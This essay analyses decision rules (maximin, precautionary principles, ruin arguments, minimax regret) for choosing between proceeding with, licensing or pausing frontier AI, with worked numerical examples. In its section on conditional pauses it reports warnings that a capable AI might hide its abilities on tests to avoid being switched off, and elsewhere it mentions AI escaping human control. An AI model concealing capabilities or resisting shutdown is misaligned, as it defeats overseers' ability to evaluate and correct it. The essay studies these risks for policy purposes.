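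A simple formula shows how much difference a little extra weight can make. Suppose a government scores each option by averaging its expected value with its worst payoff, and puts a weight of *x* on the worst payoff. With Hard at 35 percent and Very hard at 1 percent, License has an expected value of 62.2 and Pause has 19.8. Their scores are equal when

62.2(1 − *x*) − 1000*x* = 19.8(1 − *x*),

or *x* = about 4 percent. With any more weight than that on the worst case, Pause wins. In this example, then, moderate risk avoidance leads to much the same policy as strict maximin. But the result now depends on the payoffs and the probabilities, so someone can challenge it by disputing them. Under strict maximin, such evidence would have no effect.

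The case for applying maximin to AI is weakest on the condition about gains, because almost everyone cares about what advanced AI might bring. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. In a discussion of nuclear power, the philosopher Jon Elster set a stricter condition, recommending maximin when the alternatives have the same best outcome. The best outcomes in the example are 100, 80 and 20, so it does not meet his condition.

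Defenders of maximin can read the condition less literally. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Aldred interprets it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain could outweigh them. People could then care a great deal about curing diseases and still refuse to risk extinction for it. This fits how many people talk about human survival. But if no gain could outweigh even a small credible chance of extinction, society would also have to give up other valuable activities that carry such a chance. Most people don't reason that way about biological research or nuclear weapons.

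A more promising defence is that a pause delays the gains without destroying them. If it lasts two years, the government only has to care little about getting the benefits two years sooner. That is much easier to accept, but a short pause may not guarantee the minimum. Unless safety research succeeds in the meantime, the danger returns when development resumes, and the worst case for the whole plan is still −1000. A pause long enough to rule out catastrophe could last for decades, and the government would then have to care little about the much larger gains it gives up.

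### Sunstein's objections

Sunstein's 2024 essay considers several objections to maximin. One is that the argument for it is trivial. If people can remove an unknown risk of catastrophe for $1, they should pay the dollar, and they don't need a theory to see why. The rule becomes interesting only when precaution is expensive, and then the condition about gains no longer holds.

Sunstein largely accepts this objection. Following maximin on climate change would mean spending enormous sums immediately, with higher energy prices and probably more unemployment and poverty. In a pandemic, it might mean ordering people to stay at home indefinitely. He concludes that anyone who wants to use maximin to decide such cases has to drop Rawls's condition about gains and defend the rule without it, though he doesn't conclude that such measures are always wrong. Arbel, Tokson and Lin do this openly when they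 say that avoiding extinction may justify giving up massive gains.

Economists have also objected since the 1970s that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Sunstein illustrates this with two options. The first offers a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth and welfare and a 0.0001 percent chance of a terrible outcome. The second offers a 60 percent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 percent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin selects the second, which almost nobody would want.

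Sunstein replies that the objection fails because it relies on probabilities that the chooser is supposed to lack. Maximin is a rule for Knightian uncertainty, and using it there doesn't show how a person would treat known odds. Rawls gave a different answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He denied that his choosers were timid by nature and held that even someone who enjoys gambling should choose conservatively when her basic interests are at stake, much as sensible people buy insurance.

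However, Sunstein concedes that the objection has force under bounded uncertainty. He gives a case in which officials know only that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent. If that were the range for Very hard, License would have an expected value of at least 72 and Pause about 20, but maximin would still select Pause because it ignores the range, which is useful information. Ignoring a range of 1 to 20 percent does less harm in the example, because a cautious rule that used the range would also select Pause.

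Sunstein also imagines a society that applies maximin to everything. It faces 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards with catastrophic outcomes and unknown probabilities. It also faces an equal number of hazards that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, with known probabilities from 1 to 90 percent. Removing any one hazard is expensive. Under maximin, the society would spend on the catastrophic hazards first. After dealing with even one of them, it might have nothing left for an extremely bad event that is 90 percent likely, and its spending on safety could leave it in real poverty.

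This is a strong argument against using maximin for policy in general, but its force against a pause on AI depends on how many threats are comparable. Phillips-Robins, who rejects the precautionary principle in favour of cost-benefit analysis, lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics and extreme climate change alongside AI. That is uncomfortably many threats, but far fewer than 1,000. A pause also differs from most precautions because its main drawback is forgone benefits. It might free some money for other hazards in the short run, though it could also delay AI tools that would help with them.

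Some of the evidence against maximin comes from how it has been used. Elster used it to argue about nuclear power and Gardiner to argue about genetically modified crops, and Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date. When a technology turns out well after such warnings, it suggests that people too easily judge threats to be credible and benefits to be dispensable. It doesn't prove that the earlier caution was unreasonable, since those who urged it didn't know how the technology would turn out.

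### Where Sunstein ends up

Sunstein has changed his emphasis several times. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), he called maximin appealing whenever uncertainty is present and proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks without known probabilities. By 2020 he thought maximin a terrible idea in general, with four exceptions. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis could already justify removing the worst case, so maximin adds little. The third covers fat tails, in which very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones, and the fourth covers Knightian uncertainty. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he sounded more favourable again, saying the rule may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate.

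In 2024 he suggested that officials ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. For example, suppose a new technology would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Under maximin, a government would ban it to avoid the $10 million loss, which would be foolish if the government could easily absorb that loss.

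In the AI example, the worst case of License is 1,000 points below that of Pause, and choosing Pause gives up at most 60 points compared with License. Sunstein's questions therefore favour Pause. But answering them requires measuring the outcomes, so maximin loses its practical advantage of needing only a ranking. A person who expected AI to end most disease and poverty would replace the 60 with a far larger number. Sunstein warns that new technologies may offer "miracles", meaning extraordinarily good outcomes of low or unknown probability, and that precautions can eliminate them along with the disasters.

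He concluded in 2024 that maximin makes the most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, neither option offers hugely greater gains, and following the rule doesn't cause extremely large losses. AI fits the first condition much better than the other two. Yet he ends by calling strong protective measures reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as a possible case. He is willing to risk society taking too many precautions as a result.

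He doesn't derive this conclusion from maximin. He writes that in the hardest cases no simple rule is defensible, and decision theory can't supply the judgement that officials have to make. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still listed among its unsolved problems which decision-making approaches can handle trade-offs when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to quantify.

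### Regulation or a total halt

Tokson uses maximin to defend "meaningful regulation" and describes California's SB 1047, a bill to impose basic safety requirements on developers of frontier models, as a small step in the right direction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill later that month. Arbel, Tokson and Lin say that regulation doesn't mean a complete ban. They propose a licensing system in which companies would need approval before developing a new AI system or using one in a new setting, with oversight at every stage from design to release.

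Strict maximin doesn't support that proposal in the example. License and Proceed have the same worst payoff, −1000, because a dangerous system can pass its tests. Licensing prevents the catastrophe in Hard, but this doesn't improve its ranking because strict maximin compares only the worst outcomes. A common refinement breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, which puts License (60) ahead of Proceed (−1000) but still behind Pause.

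The difficulty is with Tokson's fourth premise, that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk. Reducing a risk usually means making the catastrophe less likely, whereas maximin requires an option that rules it out. A safety law that cut the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 1 percent would be a huge achievement, but its worst case would still be extinction.

Supporters of licensing could repair the argument by claiming that good tests would catch every dangerous model. Very hard would then be removed from the list and maximin would select License, but few people who worry about AI trust tests that much. Supporters could instead adopt a rule that takes into account how much an option lowers the probability of disaster, though they would then be relying on a range of probabilities again. The Gilboa–Schmeidler rule is one example, and it selected License when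 the chance of Very hard was between 1 and 4 percent.

Maximin doesn't necessarily support a pause either. A pause leaves existing systems running, and if there were a credible chance that they could cause a catastrophe by themselves, the worst payoff of Pause would also be −1000. If shutting down every advanced system removed that danger and had a payoff of −50 in every state, maximin would select the shutdown, since −50 is better than −1000, even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million. Similarly, if the danger could return when a five-year pause ended, maximin would favour extending the pause for as long as that remained a credible possibility.

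## Precaution triggered by a credible threat of catastrophe

Maximin gives a far-fetched disaster as much weight as a likely one. Catastrophe-triggered precaution applies only once a threat is credible, and until then the government may decide in other ways. Gardiner's principle is one such rule, and others require much milder action.

### Harm, evidence and action

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts (explained in Turner and Hartzell, *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, 2004). The damage condition is how bad the possible harm must be. The knowledge condition is how strong the evidence must be that the activity could cause that harm. The remedy is what must happen when both conditions are met, which could range from a ban to research into alternatives.

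Suppose a company plans to train a model far more capable than any existing one. Researchers have published serious arguments that it could escape human control, but no test has shown that it would. The verdict depends on how lawmakers fill in the three parts:

| Harm that counts | Evidence that counts | Action | Verdict on the planned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | A serious scientific argument | Test before release | Test first |
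| Extinction or loss of control | A serious scientific argument | No training until the developer proves safety | Ban |
| Extinction or loss of control | A failed safety test | No training until the developer proves safety | Go ahead for now |
| Extinction or loss of control | Bare possibility | No training until the developer proves safety | Ban, along with almost any other new model |
| Any harm to health | A serious scientific argument | No training until the developer proves safety | Ban, along with many weaker models |

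Two people could both support "the precautionary principle" for AI and want opposite policies, because they could disagree about which harms count, how much evidence is needed, and what action to take. With the same evidence and the same feared harm, one might require testing first and the other a ban. If the evidence must include a failed test, the company can continue. If any harm to health counts, the ban extends to ordinary chatbots that sometimes give bad medical advice.

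Official versions differ just as much. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, ranks them by strictness. In the weak version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, Wisconsin, calls for precautions against any threat to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. A "super-strong" version prohibits the activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. Kaivanto notes that, read literally, this demands 100 percent certainty, more than a criminal conviction requires. No AI developer could provide it, because a finite number of tests can't prove that a model will never do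 something.

The Rio version of the precautionary principle is weak because it rules out only one excuse for inaction. As Turner and Hartzell point out, someone who takes no precautions still complies with it if they don't cite scientific uncertainty as the reason. A government could therefore comply and still refuse to regulate AI on the ground that regulation is too expensive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel replies that even this weak version excludes any decision method that leads to inaction whenever the numbers are missing, such as a cost-benefit analysis that can't begin without probabilities.

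### How credible the threat must be

Manson mainly criticized what he called the "catastrophe principle", which requires action against any catastrophe that is merely possible. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. The standard reply is that God might punish people who believe for that reason. Similarly, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. A pause on AI might leave humanity without the tools to stop a pandemic, so the catastrophe principle would forbid both pausing and going ahead.

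Sunstein makes a similar objection to strong precautionary principles in general. The economist Alan Randall replies that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. The reply is good, but it works only if someone can compare the two dangers, which requires a higher standard of evidence than bare possibility.

The philosopher David Resnik proposes such a standard, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A threat counts if it is plausible, meaning that there are scientific arguments for it, based for example on precedent, analogy or consistency with other knowledge. A person can find a threat plausible and still think it almost certainly won't happen. Under this standard, someone who objects that a pause could cause a nuclear war has to explain how. But the standard excludes only the most far-fetched scenarios.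 Loss of control over AI and a pandemic that better AI could have stopped both meet it, so officials would still have to weigh one against the other.

Raising the standard further creates what Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem. The more evidence a rule requires before something counts as a threat, the less the rule applies where the science is uncertain, which is where people wanted a precautionary rule.

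As with Gardiner's condition, a high standard also makes the rule depend on probabilities again. Suppose a rule requires Pause whenever the chance of Very hard is above 1 percent. If officials put that chance at 2 percent and the chance of Hard at 35 percent, they have to pause, even though License has a much higher expected value. With a threshold of 5 percent, the rule would always give the same choice between License and Pause as expected value, so it would add nothing.

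The threshold makes the officials' task easier because they only have to decide whether the danger exceeds it. With a threshold of 1 percent, people who estimate the danger at 10 percent and at 30 percent can agree to act. But that threshold would not end the dispute about AI, because published estimates of the probability of extinction fall both above and below 1 percent.

### Catastrophic harm and irreversible harm

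*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes separate principles for catastrophic and irreversible harms. The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle applies when nobody can undo a harm and regulators don't know how large or how likely it is. Under this principle, regulators should pay for an "option", the ability to prevent the harm later, once they know more.

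Extinction would be both catastrophic and irreversible, but some dangers are only one of these. A virus designed with AI might kill many millions of people, which would be a catastrophe even if humanity eventually recovered. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, is irreversible even if little harm follows.

*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) gives three grounds for taking special care with catastrophes. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians delay when the costs of a precaution are immediate and the benefits are far in the future. And sometimes the uncertainty is Knightian, meaning that probabilities can't be assigned to the outcomes. Only the third is a reason to depart from expected value. The first two suggest that officials will apply expected value badly, so even someone who relies on it could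 accept much of the principle as a correction for predictable mistakes.

There is some historical evidence of such delay. Steel reviewed cases in which governments responded too late to a hazard and cases that critics had called excessive precaution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that delays had often led to serious and lasting harm, while the supposedly excessive precautions had often never become regulations. Those that did were mostly limited and easy to reverse, like the US warning label on products containing saccharin. This evidence supports acting earlier when precautions are cheap, but it is much weaker support for a pause on frontier AI, which would cost far more.

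The idea of buying an option is easy to show in the example. Take the probabilities at which License and Pause tie at 19: 60 percent for Easy, 35 percent for Hard and 5 percent for Very hard. Suppose that a short halt costs 10 points in every state, but reveals whether the world is in Very hard before the government has to choose between License and Pause. The government would then license in Easy and Hard and stay paused in Very hard, for an expected value of

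0.60 × 70 + 0.35 × 50 + 0.05 × (−10) = 59.

The halt would be worthwhile as long as it meant losing fewer than 50 points. But if it revealed nothing, the government would face the same tie as before and be 10 points worse off. The irreversible-harm principle therefore supports a short pause only if people are likely to learn something important during it.

### Losses with no recovery

People often accept a small chance of loss because good and bad luck even out over time. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) compares a coin flip that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails with a guaranteed $4. Reasonable people may disagree about which to choose if the offer is made once. If it is repeated many times, nearly everyone should prefer the gamble, because it will almost certainly average close to $5 a flip.

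This reasoning assumes that a loser can keep playing. In 2014 Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, and four co-authors based a case for precaution on situations in which that assumption fails. They call such a loss "ruin". If each round carries a chance *p* of ruin, and the rounds are independent, the chance of surviving *n* rounds is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each round carries a 1 percent chance of ruin, the cumulative chance is about 10 percent after 10 rounds and 63 percent after 100, and it approaches certainty as the rounds continue. Taleb and his co-authors concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is unsuitable for irreversible harms that can spread through a whole system, and they used this argument to call for severe limits on genetically modified crops.

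Extinction is ruin in the fullest sense, and AI development resembles a series of rounds because each new generation of models brings a fresh danger. The argument is a useful warning against approving one model after another because each looks safe enough by itself. But ruin doesn't become certain if the danger shrinks quickly enough. If the chance of ruin started at 1 percent and halved with each generation as safety methods improved, the total would stay below 2 percent over any number of generations. The chance per generation could also rise if models become more capable faster than people learn to control them. A government can't use the formula to determine which of these to expect.

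The total risk also depends on the number of rounds. A one-in-a-billion chance of ruin per model, repeated over a thousand models, adds up to about one in a million, which most people would accept in exchange for large benefits. A fixed-length pause doesn't help if the later rounds are no safer. If ten rounds at 1 percent each follow a five-year halt, the chance of ruin over those rounds is still about 10 percent.

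For a gamble that people take only once, Buchak offers another form of moderate risk avoidance, which adjusts the weight of every outcome and not only the worst. In one version, the chooser starts from an option's worst payoff and multiplies each possible improvement by the square of its probability. With Hard at 35 percent and the chance of Very hard written as *q*, as before, the scores are

License: −1000 + 1060 × (1 − *q*)² + 20 × (0.65 − *q*)²

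Pause: 20 × (1 − *q*)².

Pausing is the better choice when *q* is above about 2.3 percent, compared with 5 percent under expected value. Buchak argues that someone choosing for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown should be about as cautious as a reasonable person could be. That would support precautions against fairly small chances of disaster, though large enough benefits could still justify taking the risk.

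### Whether international law already requires precaution

The argument of Druzin and colleagues that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI has four main steps:

1. AI might cause human extinction, and scientists disagree about whether it will. This meets the usual legal trigger, a threat of serious or irreversible damage without full scientific certainty.
2. The precautionary principle has spread from environmental treaties to public health, chemicals and biotechnology, and is now a general principle of international law.
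3. The principle obliges states to act and doesn't merely permit it. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea tied precaution to states' duty of due diligence, which applies when there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
4. The right to life requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats that come from private companies or cross borders.

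They conclude that states must assess the danger and regulate AI development. They rely on human rights law partly because it has courts and committees that can hear complaints. Some of these bodies have already considered distant or uncertain harms. In a case against Australia, for example, the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats to life from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years away.

The second step is the weakest. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The 2011 ruling mentioned only a trend in that direction, and it concerned seabed mining. The Human Rights Committee endorsed a precautionary approach to the right to life when discussing environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to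 protect life to dangerous activities, such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes, whose danger to life was already well known. A court would have to go considerably further to apply that duty to a danger whose existence experts dispute.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that states must pause AI. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open, and the rulings they cite give states some freedom to choose their methods, including licensing and supervision. The argument would better support a pause if developers had to prove their systems were safe. Druzin and colleagues favour that rule, partly because developers hold most of the relevant information, but acknowledge that it doesn't yet have enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a 2010 dispute about pulp mills.

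The law gives clearer support to a state that has to defend its restrictions on AI. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeals body held that a government setting health policy may rely on a qualified and respected minority opinion. A government that restricted imports of AI systems it considered dangerous could cite that ruling even if most experts thought the danger was small.

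### Pausing after a failed test

A conditional pause uses a test result as its knowledge condition. Developers continue until a model shows a dangerous capability, then stop until they have dealt with it. Supporters argue that this lets safety researchers study more capable models and is easier to agree on, since nobody has to stop before there is evidence of danger.

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), describe a version for several companies. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as designing biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same, even if their own models have not failed a test. The companies also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. Researchers then investigate the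 problem and add safeguards, and work resumes only after the models meet set safety thresholds.

This scheme goes further than licensing, which stops only the system that fails. It makes sense if similar models are likely to develop similar dangers, but it gives companies a reason not to look for them. Alaga and Schuett consider four ways to enforce it: public pressure, an agreement between developers, contracts with a shared auditor, and law. An agreement between competitors to stop work might violate antitrust law, but using a shared auditor could reduce that risk.

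The main problem is that the trigger may come too late. Capabilities can appear unexpectedly as models grow, so a developer may discover a danger only after the model exists. Druzin and colleagues describe a more extreme case in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that it far surpasses humans within months or even minutes. A rule that required a failed test before a pause might then leave no time to pause.

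Developers may also miss the trigger. They might skip tests to release a model sooner, or have no test for the capability that matters. Druzin and colleagues warn that a very capable system might hide its abilities to avoid being switched off. Passing a test would then be weak evidence of safety.

The example gives a rough idea of how reliable the tests would have to be. Suppose a conditional pause has the same payoffs as License in Easy and Hard, and that its payoff in Very hard is 0 if improved tests catch the danger in time and −1000 if they miss it. If the probability of Hard is 35 percent and that of Very hard is 10 percent, a conditional pause has a higher expected value than an immediate one when the tests catch the danger more than 53 percent of the time. If the probability of Very hard is 20 percent, they would have to catch it about 80 percent of the time. False alarms would raise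 both thresholds.

Kaivanto reaches a similar conclusion with a model from signal detection theory, which studies how to act on imperfect evidence. A regulator can make two mistakes, stopping a safe technology or allowing a dangerous one. If one mistake has a much higher expected loss than the other, the regulator should act at once to avoid it. If the expected losses are closer, the best policy is to wait and monitor. But if the evidence can't distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones, waiting is never the best policy, and the regulator should avoid whichever mistake has the higher expected loss. In the example, when the probability of Very hard is 5 percent, wrongly choosing Pause and wrongly choosing License each have an expected loss of 50. Above 5 percent, a government with uninformative tests should pause immediately.

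Developers could stop earlier by setting the trigger at weaker capabilities that usually appear before dangerous ones. Alaga and Schuett recognise that a pause is so disruptive that it should be rare, which calls for a high threshold, but that a high threshold makes it more likely that a dangerous model will not trigger a pause. They do not specify a level. A lower threshold gives more protection but causes more unnecessary pauses, and one that today's best models already exceed would amount to an immediate pause.

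## Minimax regret: comparing the cost of being wrong in each direction

Minimax regret compares a regulator's two possible mistakes, allowing a dangerous system and stopping a safe one, by the loss each would cause. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested the rule in a 1951 review of a book by Wald. According to Dominitz and Manski, Savage found it too pessimistic to consider only the worst states of the world.

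An option's regret in a given state is its shortfall from the best payoff available there. For option *c* in state *s*, in the notation used earlier, that is

max over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*),

where *d* runs over all the available options. The rule selects the *c* that minimises the largest regret,

max over *s* of [max over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*)].

In the common example, the best available payoffs are 100 in Easy, 60 in Hard and 0 in Very hard. Subtracting each option's payoffs from these gives the regret table:

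| | Easy | Hard | Very hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 1060 | 1000 | 1060 |
| License | 20 | 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Pause | 80 | 40 | 0 | 80 |

Minimax regret therefore selects Pause. A government that pauses has at most 80 points of regret, which it incurs if AI was safe all along. Its regret from licensing is greatest if a catastrophe occurs that a pause would have prevented.

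Maximin also selects Pause, but it ignores the gains that a pause gives up in Easy. Under minimax regret, those gains are the only reason not to pause, and they would change the result if they were large enough (here, if Proceed yielded more than 1,020 in Easy). This answers one of the main complaints about maximin, but not the complaint that it ignores probabilities, because minimax regret doesn't use them either.

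Minimax regret also prevents a scenario that is disastrous under every option from determining the choice. Suppose that −1000 stands for an AI disaster that kills many millions, and the list of states also includes an asteroid strike that kills nearly everyone, whatever the government does about AI. In the asteroid state, License and Pause yield −2000, and Proceed yields −1999 because a richer society saves a few more people. Maximin now selects Proceed because of that one-point difference. Minimax regret still selects Pause, since no option has more than one point of regret in the asteroid state. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this as a reason why planners prefer minimax regret. In their simulation of random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, minimax regret produced an average cost of 0.329 on a scale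 from 0 to 1, compared with 0.343 for minimising the largest cost, which is maximin applied to costs.

The economist Charles Manski has long defended the rule. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) gives the central argument for it, which is that an option whose largest regret is small is close to the best choice in every possible state. In the example, Pause is never more than 80 points from the best choice, while License can be 1,000 points away.

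Minimax regret also has no default option that stands until another is proven better. It considers only the sizes of the possible losses. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, contrasts this with the usual practice in medicine, where doctors keep an old treatment unless a trial shows that a new one is better. The standard statistical test limits the chance of switching wrongly to 5 percent, but accepts a 10 to 20 percent chance of wrongly staying with the old treatment. It also ignores how much harm each mistake would do. A regulator who waited for proof that a model was dangerous would similarly favour one side, as would one who banned every model until its developer proved it safe.

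### Two options and a probability of one half

Suppose a government must either proceed or pause, and AI is either safe or unsafe. If AI is safe, proceeding yields *G* more than pausing. If it is unsafe, proceeding yields *L* less. The largest regret from pausing is then *G*, and the largest regret from proceeding is *L*, so minimax regret selects a pause exactly when *L* is greater than *G*.

Now suppose the government uses expected value instead, and puts the chance that AI is unsafe at *p*. Pausing is better when

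*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*, or *p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If *p* is one half, this condition also reduces to *L* > *G*. So a government that uses minimax regret to choose between two options makes the same choice as one that maximises expected value and thinks AI is as likely to be unsafe as safe, even though minimax regret doesn't require a probability.

That probability may be far from what the government believes. Suppose the only options are License and Pause, and the only states are Easy and Very hard. License scores 60 points more than Pause in Easy and 1,000 fewer in Very hard, so expected value favors Pause once the chance of Very hard exceeds 5.7 percent. An official who put that chance at 3 percent would expect License to do better by about 28 points. Minimax regret would still select Pause, as if the chance were 50 percent.

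The principle of insufficient reason also gives each state one half when there are only two. But unlike minimax regret, its results depend on how finely someone divides the states. With two options and many states, minimax regret in effect puts half the weight on the state where the first option beats the second by the most, and the other half on the state where it loses by the most.

Manski derives a similar result for officials who know only the lowest and highest payoff each option could have. If any combination of those payoffs is possible, minimax regret selects the option whose range has the higher midpoint, which is the expected payoff if the best and worst results are equally likely. In the common example, License ranges from −1000 to 80, with a midpoint of −460, and Pause ranges from 0 to 20, with a midpoint of 10, so the rule selects Pause.

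With three or more options, the choice may not fit any probabilities at all. Anderson and Zachary show this with three options whose costs in three scenarios are also their regrets:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option *x* | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Option *y* | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Option *z* | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Minimax regret selects *x*. But choosing between *y* and *z* by a fair coin toss would give average costs of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, each lower than the cost of *x* in the same scenario. So whatever the probabilities of the scenarios, either *y* or *z* has a lower expected cost than *x*. Minimax regret can therefore select a compromise that is fairly bad in every scenario, even though no beliefs about how likely the scenarios are would make it the best choice on expected cost.

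### How an option nobody picks can change the choice

Regret depends on which options are available, because the chooser compares each option with the best one. In a smaller example, suppose licensing prevents a catastrophe but not all harm from unsafe AI. License yields 80 if AI is safe and −60 if it is unsafe, while Pause yields 30 and 0. The largest regret is 60 for License and 50 for Pause, so the rule selects Pause.

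Another option, Proceed, yields 120 if AI is safe and −1,000 if it is unsafe. Its largest regret is 1,000, so nobody would pick it. But adding it raises the best payoff in the safe state from 80 to 120, which raises Pause's largest regret to 90. License's largest regret is still 60, so the rule now selects License, although the payoffs for License and Pause have not changed.

An extreme option on the other side can reverse the result again. Suppose the government could also shut down every advanced system already in use. A shutdown yields −200 if AI is safe and 40 if it is unsafe, because it removes a danger that a pause leaves in place. Nobody would pick this option either, but adding it raises License's largest regret to 100.

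| Options available | Proceed | License | Pause | Shut down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License and Pause | | 60 | 50 | | Pause |
| Proceed, License and Pause | 1000 | 60 | 90 | | License |
| All four | 1040 | 100 | 90 | 320 | Pause |

Someone in the AI debate always defends each extreme. If officials used this rule, supporters of licensing would gain by keeping unrestricted development on the list, and supporters of a pause would gain by adding a shutdown, even if neither group wanted those options adopted. Compromise proposals don't have this effect, because an option that isn't the best in any state can change the choice only by being chosen itself. This property is one of the axioms that the economist Jörg Stoye used to characterise the rule.

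Defenders of minimax regret can reply that Proceed is a real option. The White House's terms of September 2026 left companies to police themselves, so a government that pauses gives up what it could have gained by proceeding. That is a fair reason to keep Proceed on the list, but it's hard to see why the size of that gain should decide between License and Pause for someone who has already rejected Proceed as too dangerous.

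Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best choice in at least one scenario, someone can make it win by adding a suitable decoy. The decoy doesn't have to be realistic. In the common example, adding a proposal that yields 1,100 in Hard and −1,000 in the other two states would make License win, with a largest regret of 1,040 against 1,080 for Pause. They warn that companies could exploit this when a planner chooses among projects the companies have proposed.

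Pairwise comparisons under minimax regret can also form a cycle. Anderson and Zachary construct three options such that the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. If a legislature used minimax regret to vote on such options two at a time, the result would depend on the order of the votes.

No rule based on regret can avoid these problems without bringing probabilities back. Anderson and Zachary prove that if such a rule ranks two options the same way regardless of the other options, it is equivalent to expected value for some set of probabilities. As a partial remedy, they suggest comparing each option with the median result in each scenario instead of the best one, so that exaggerating the benefits of an extreme option has little effect. In the smaller example, though, adding Proceed would still switch the choice from Pause to License.

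### "Least worst regret" in British electricity planning

British planners use minimax regret under the name "least worst regret". Each year Great Britain's electricity system operator recommends how much generating capacity to secure for a future winter. Securing too little risks blackouts, while securing too much wastes money. In its 2015 report, the operator put the cost of blackouts at £17,000 per megawatt-hour of lost supply and the cost of excess capacity at £49,000 per megawatt. It considered 19 scenarios and recommended securing 47.8 gigawatts.

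Anderson and Zachary found that only two of the 19 scenarios, those with the highest and lowest costs, determined that figure. The other 17 could have changed without affecting the recommendation, as long as they stayed less extreme than those two. In 2021 a government-appointed panel of experts raised concerns about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who use the rule to avoid choosing arbitrary probabilities often choose a few scenarios in a similarly arbitrary way.

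Their result applies to any choice of a single number, provided that regret never falls as the number moves away from its best value in a scenario. At most two scenarios then determine the answer. A cap on the computing power used to train AI is such a number. If regulators set it by minimax regret, the two deciding scenarios would probably be one in which powerful AI is safe and very useful, and one in which the danger begins at an unusually low level of computing power. Experts' beliefs about the cases in between would not affect the cap.

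Anderson and Zachary suggest grouping the scenarios around a few core ones and treating each extreme scenario as less likely than its core scenario. More of the scenarios would then affect the answer, but planners would again have to make rough judgements of probability.

### Splitting a population between two treatments

Some decisions can be divided between options. Manski proved in 2007 that when neither of two medical treatments is better in every possible state, minimax regret gives each treatment to part of the population, which *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) also explains.

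Suppose a new drug would save 30 more of every 100 patients than the old one if it works, and 20 fewer if it doesn't. If all the patients get the old drug, the largest regret is 30 lives. If they all get the new one, it is 20. But if doctors give the new drug to 60 patients and the old one to 40, the largest regret is only 12. If the new drug works, 40 patients miss a 30 percent improvement, and if it doesn't, 60 patients suffer a 20 percent loss. More generally, if the new treatment could be better by *U* or worse by *V*, the share of patients who should get it is

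*U* / (*U* + *V*).

Splitting patients between the two drugs limits both kinds of error and lets doctors learn which drug works better, but laws and norms about equal treatment may forbid it. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) shows that a planner who has to give everyone the same treatment must accept a larger maximum regret. The planner then chooses the new drug if its ideal share of patients is above one half, and the old drug if it is below.

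The formula, applied mechanically to Proceed and Pause with a possible gain of 80 and a possible loss of 1,000, would give a split in which 7.4 percent of the world's AI development proceeds. This would appear to reduce the largest regret from 80 to 74, but the calculation assumes that harm is proportional to the share that proceeds. That assumption is reasonable for a harmful drug taken by 7 percent of patients, since the other 93 percent are unaffected, but if 7 percent of developers build a system that causes human extinction, everyone dies. The regret in the unsafe state is therefore 1,000 for any split that lets some development proceed, so pausing everywhere is the better choice under the rule.

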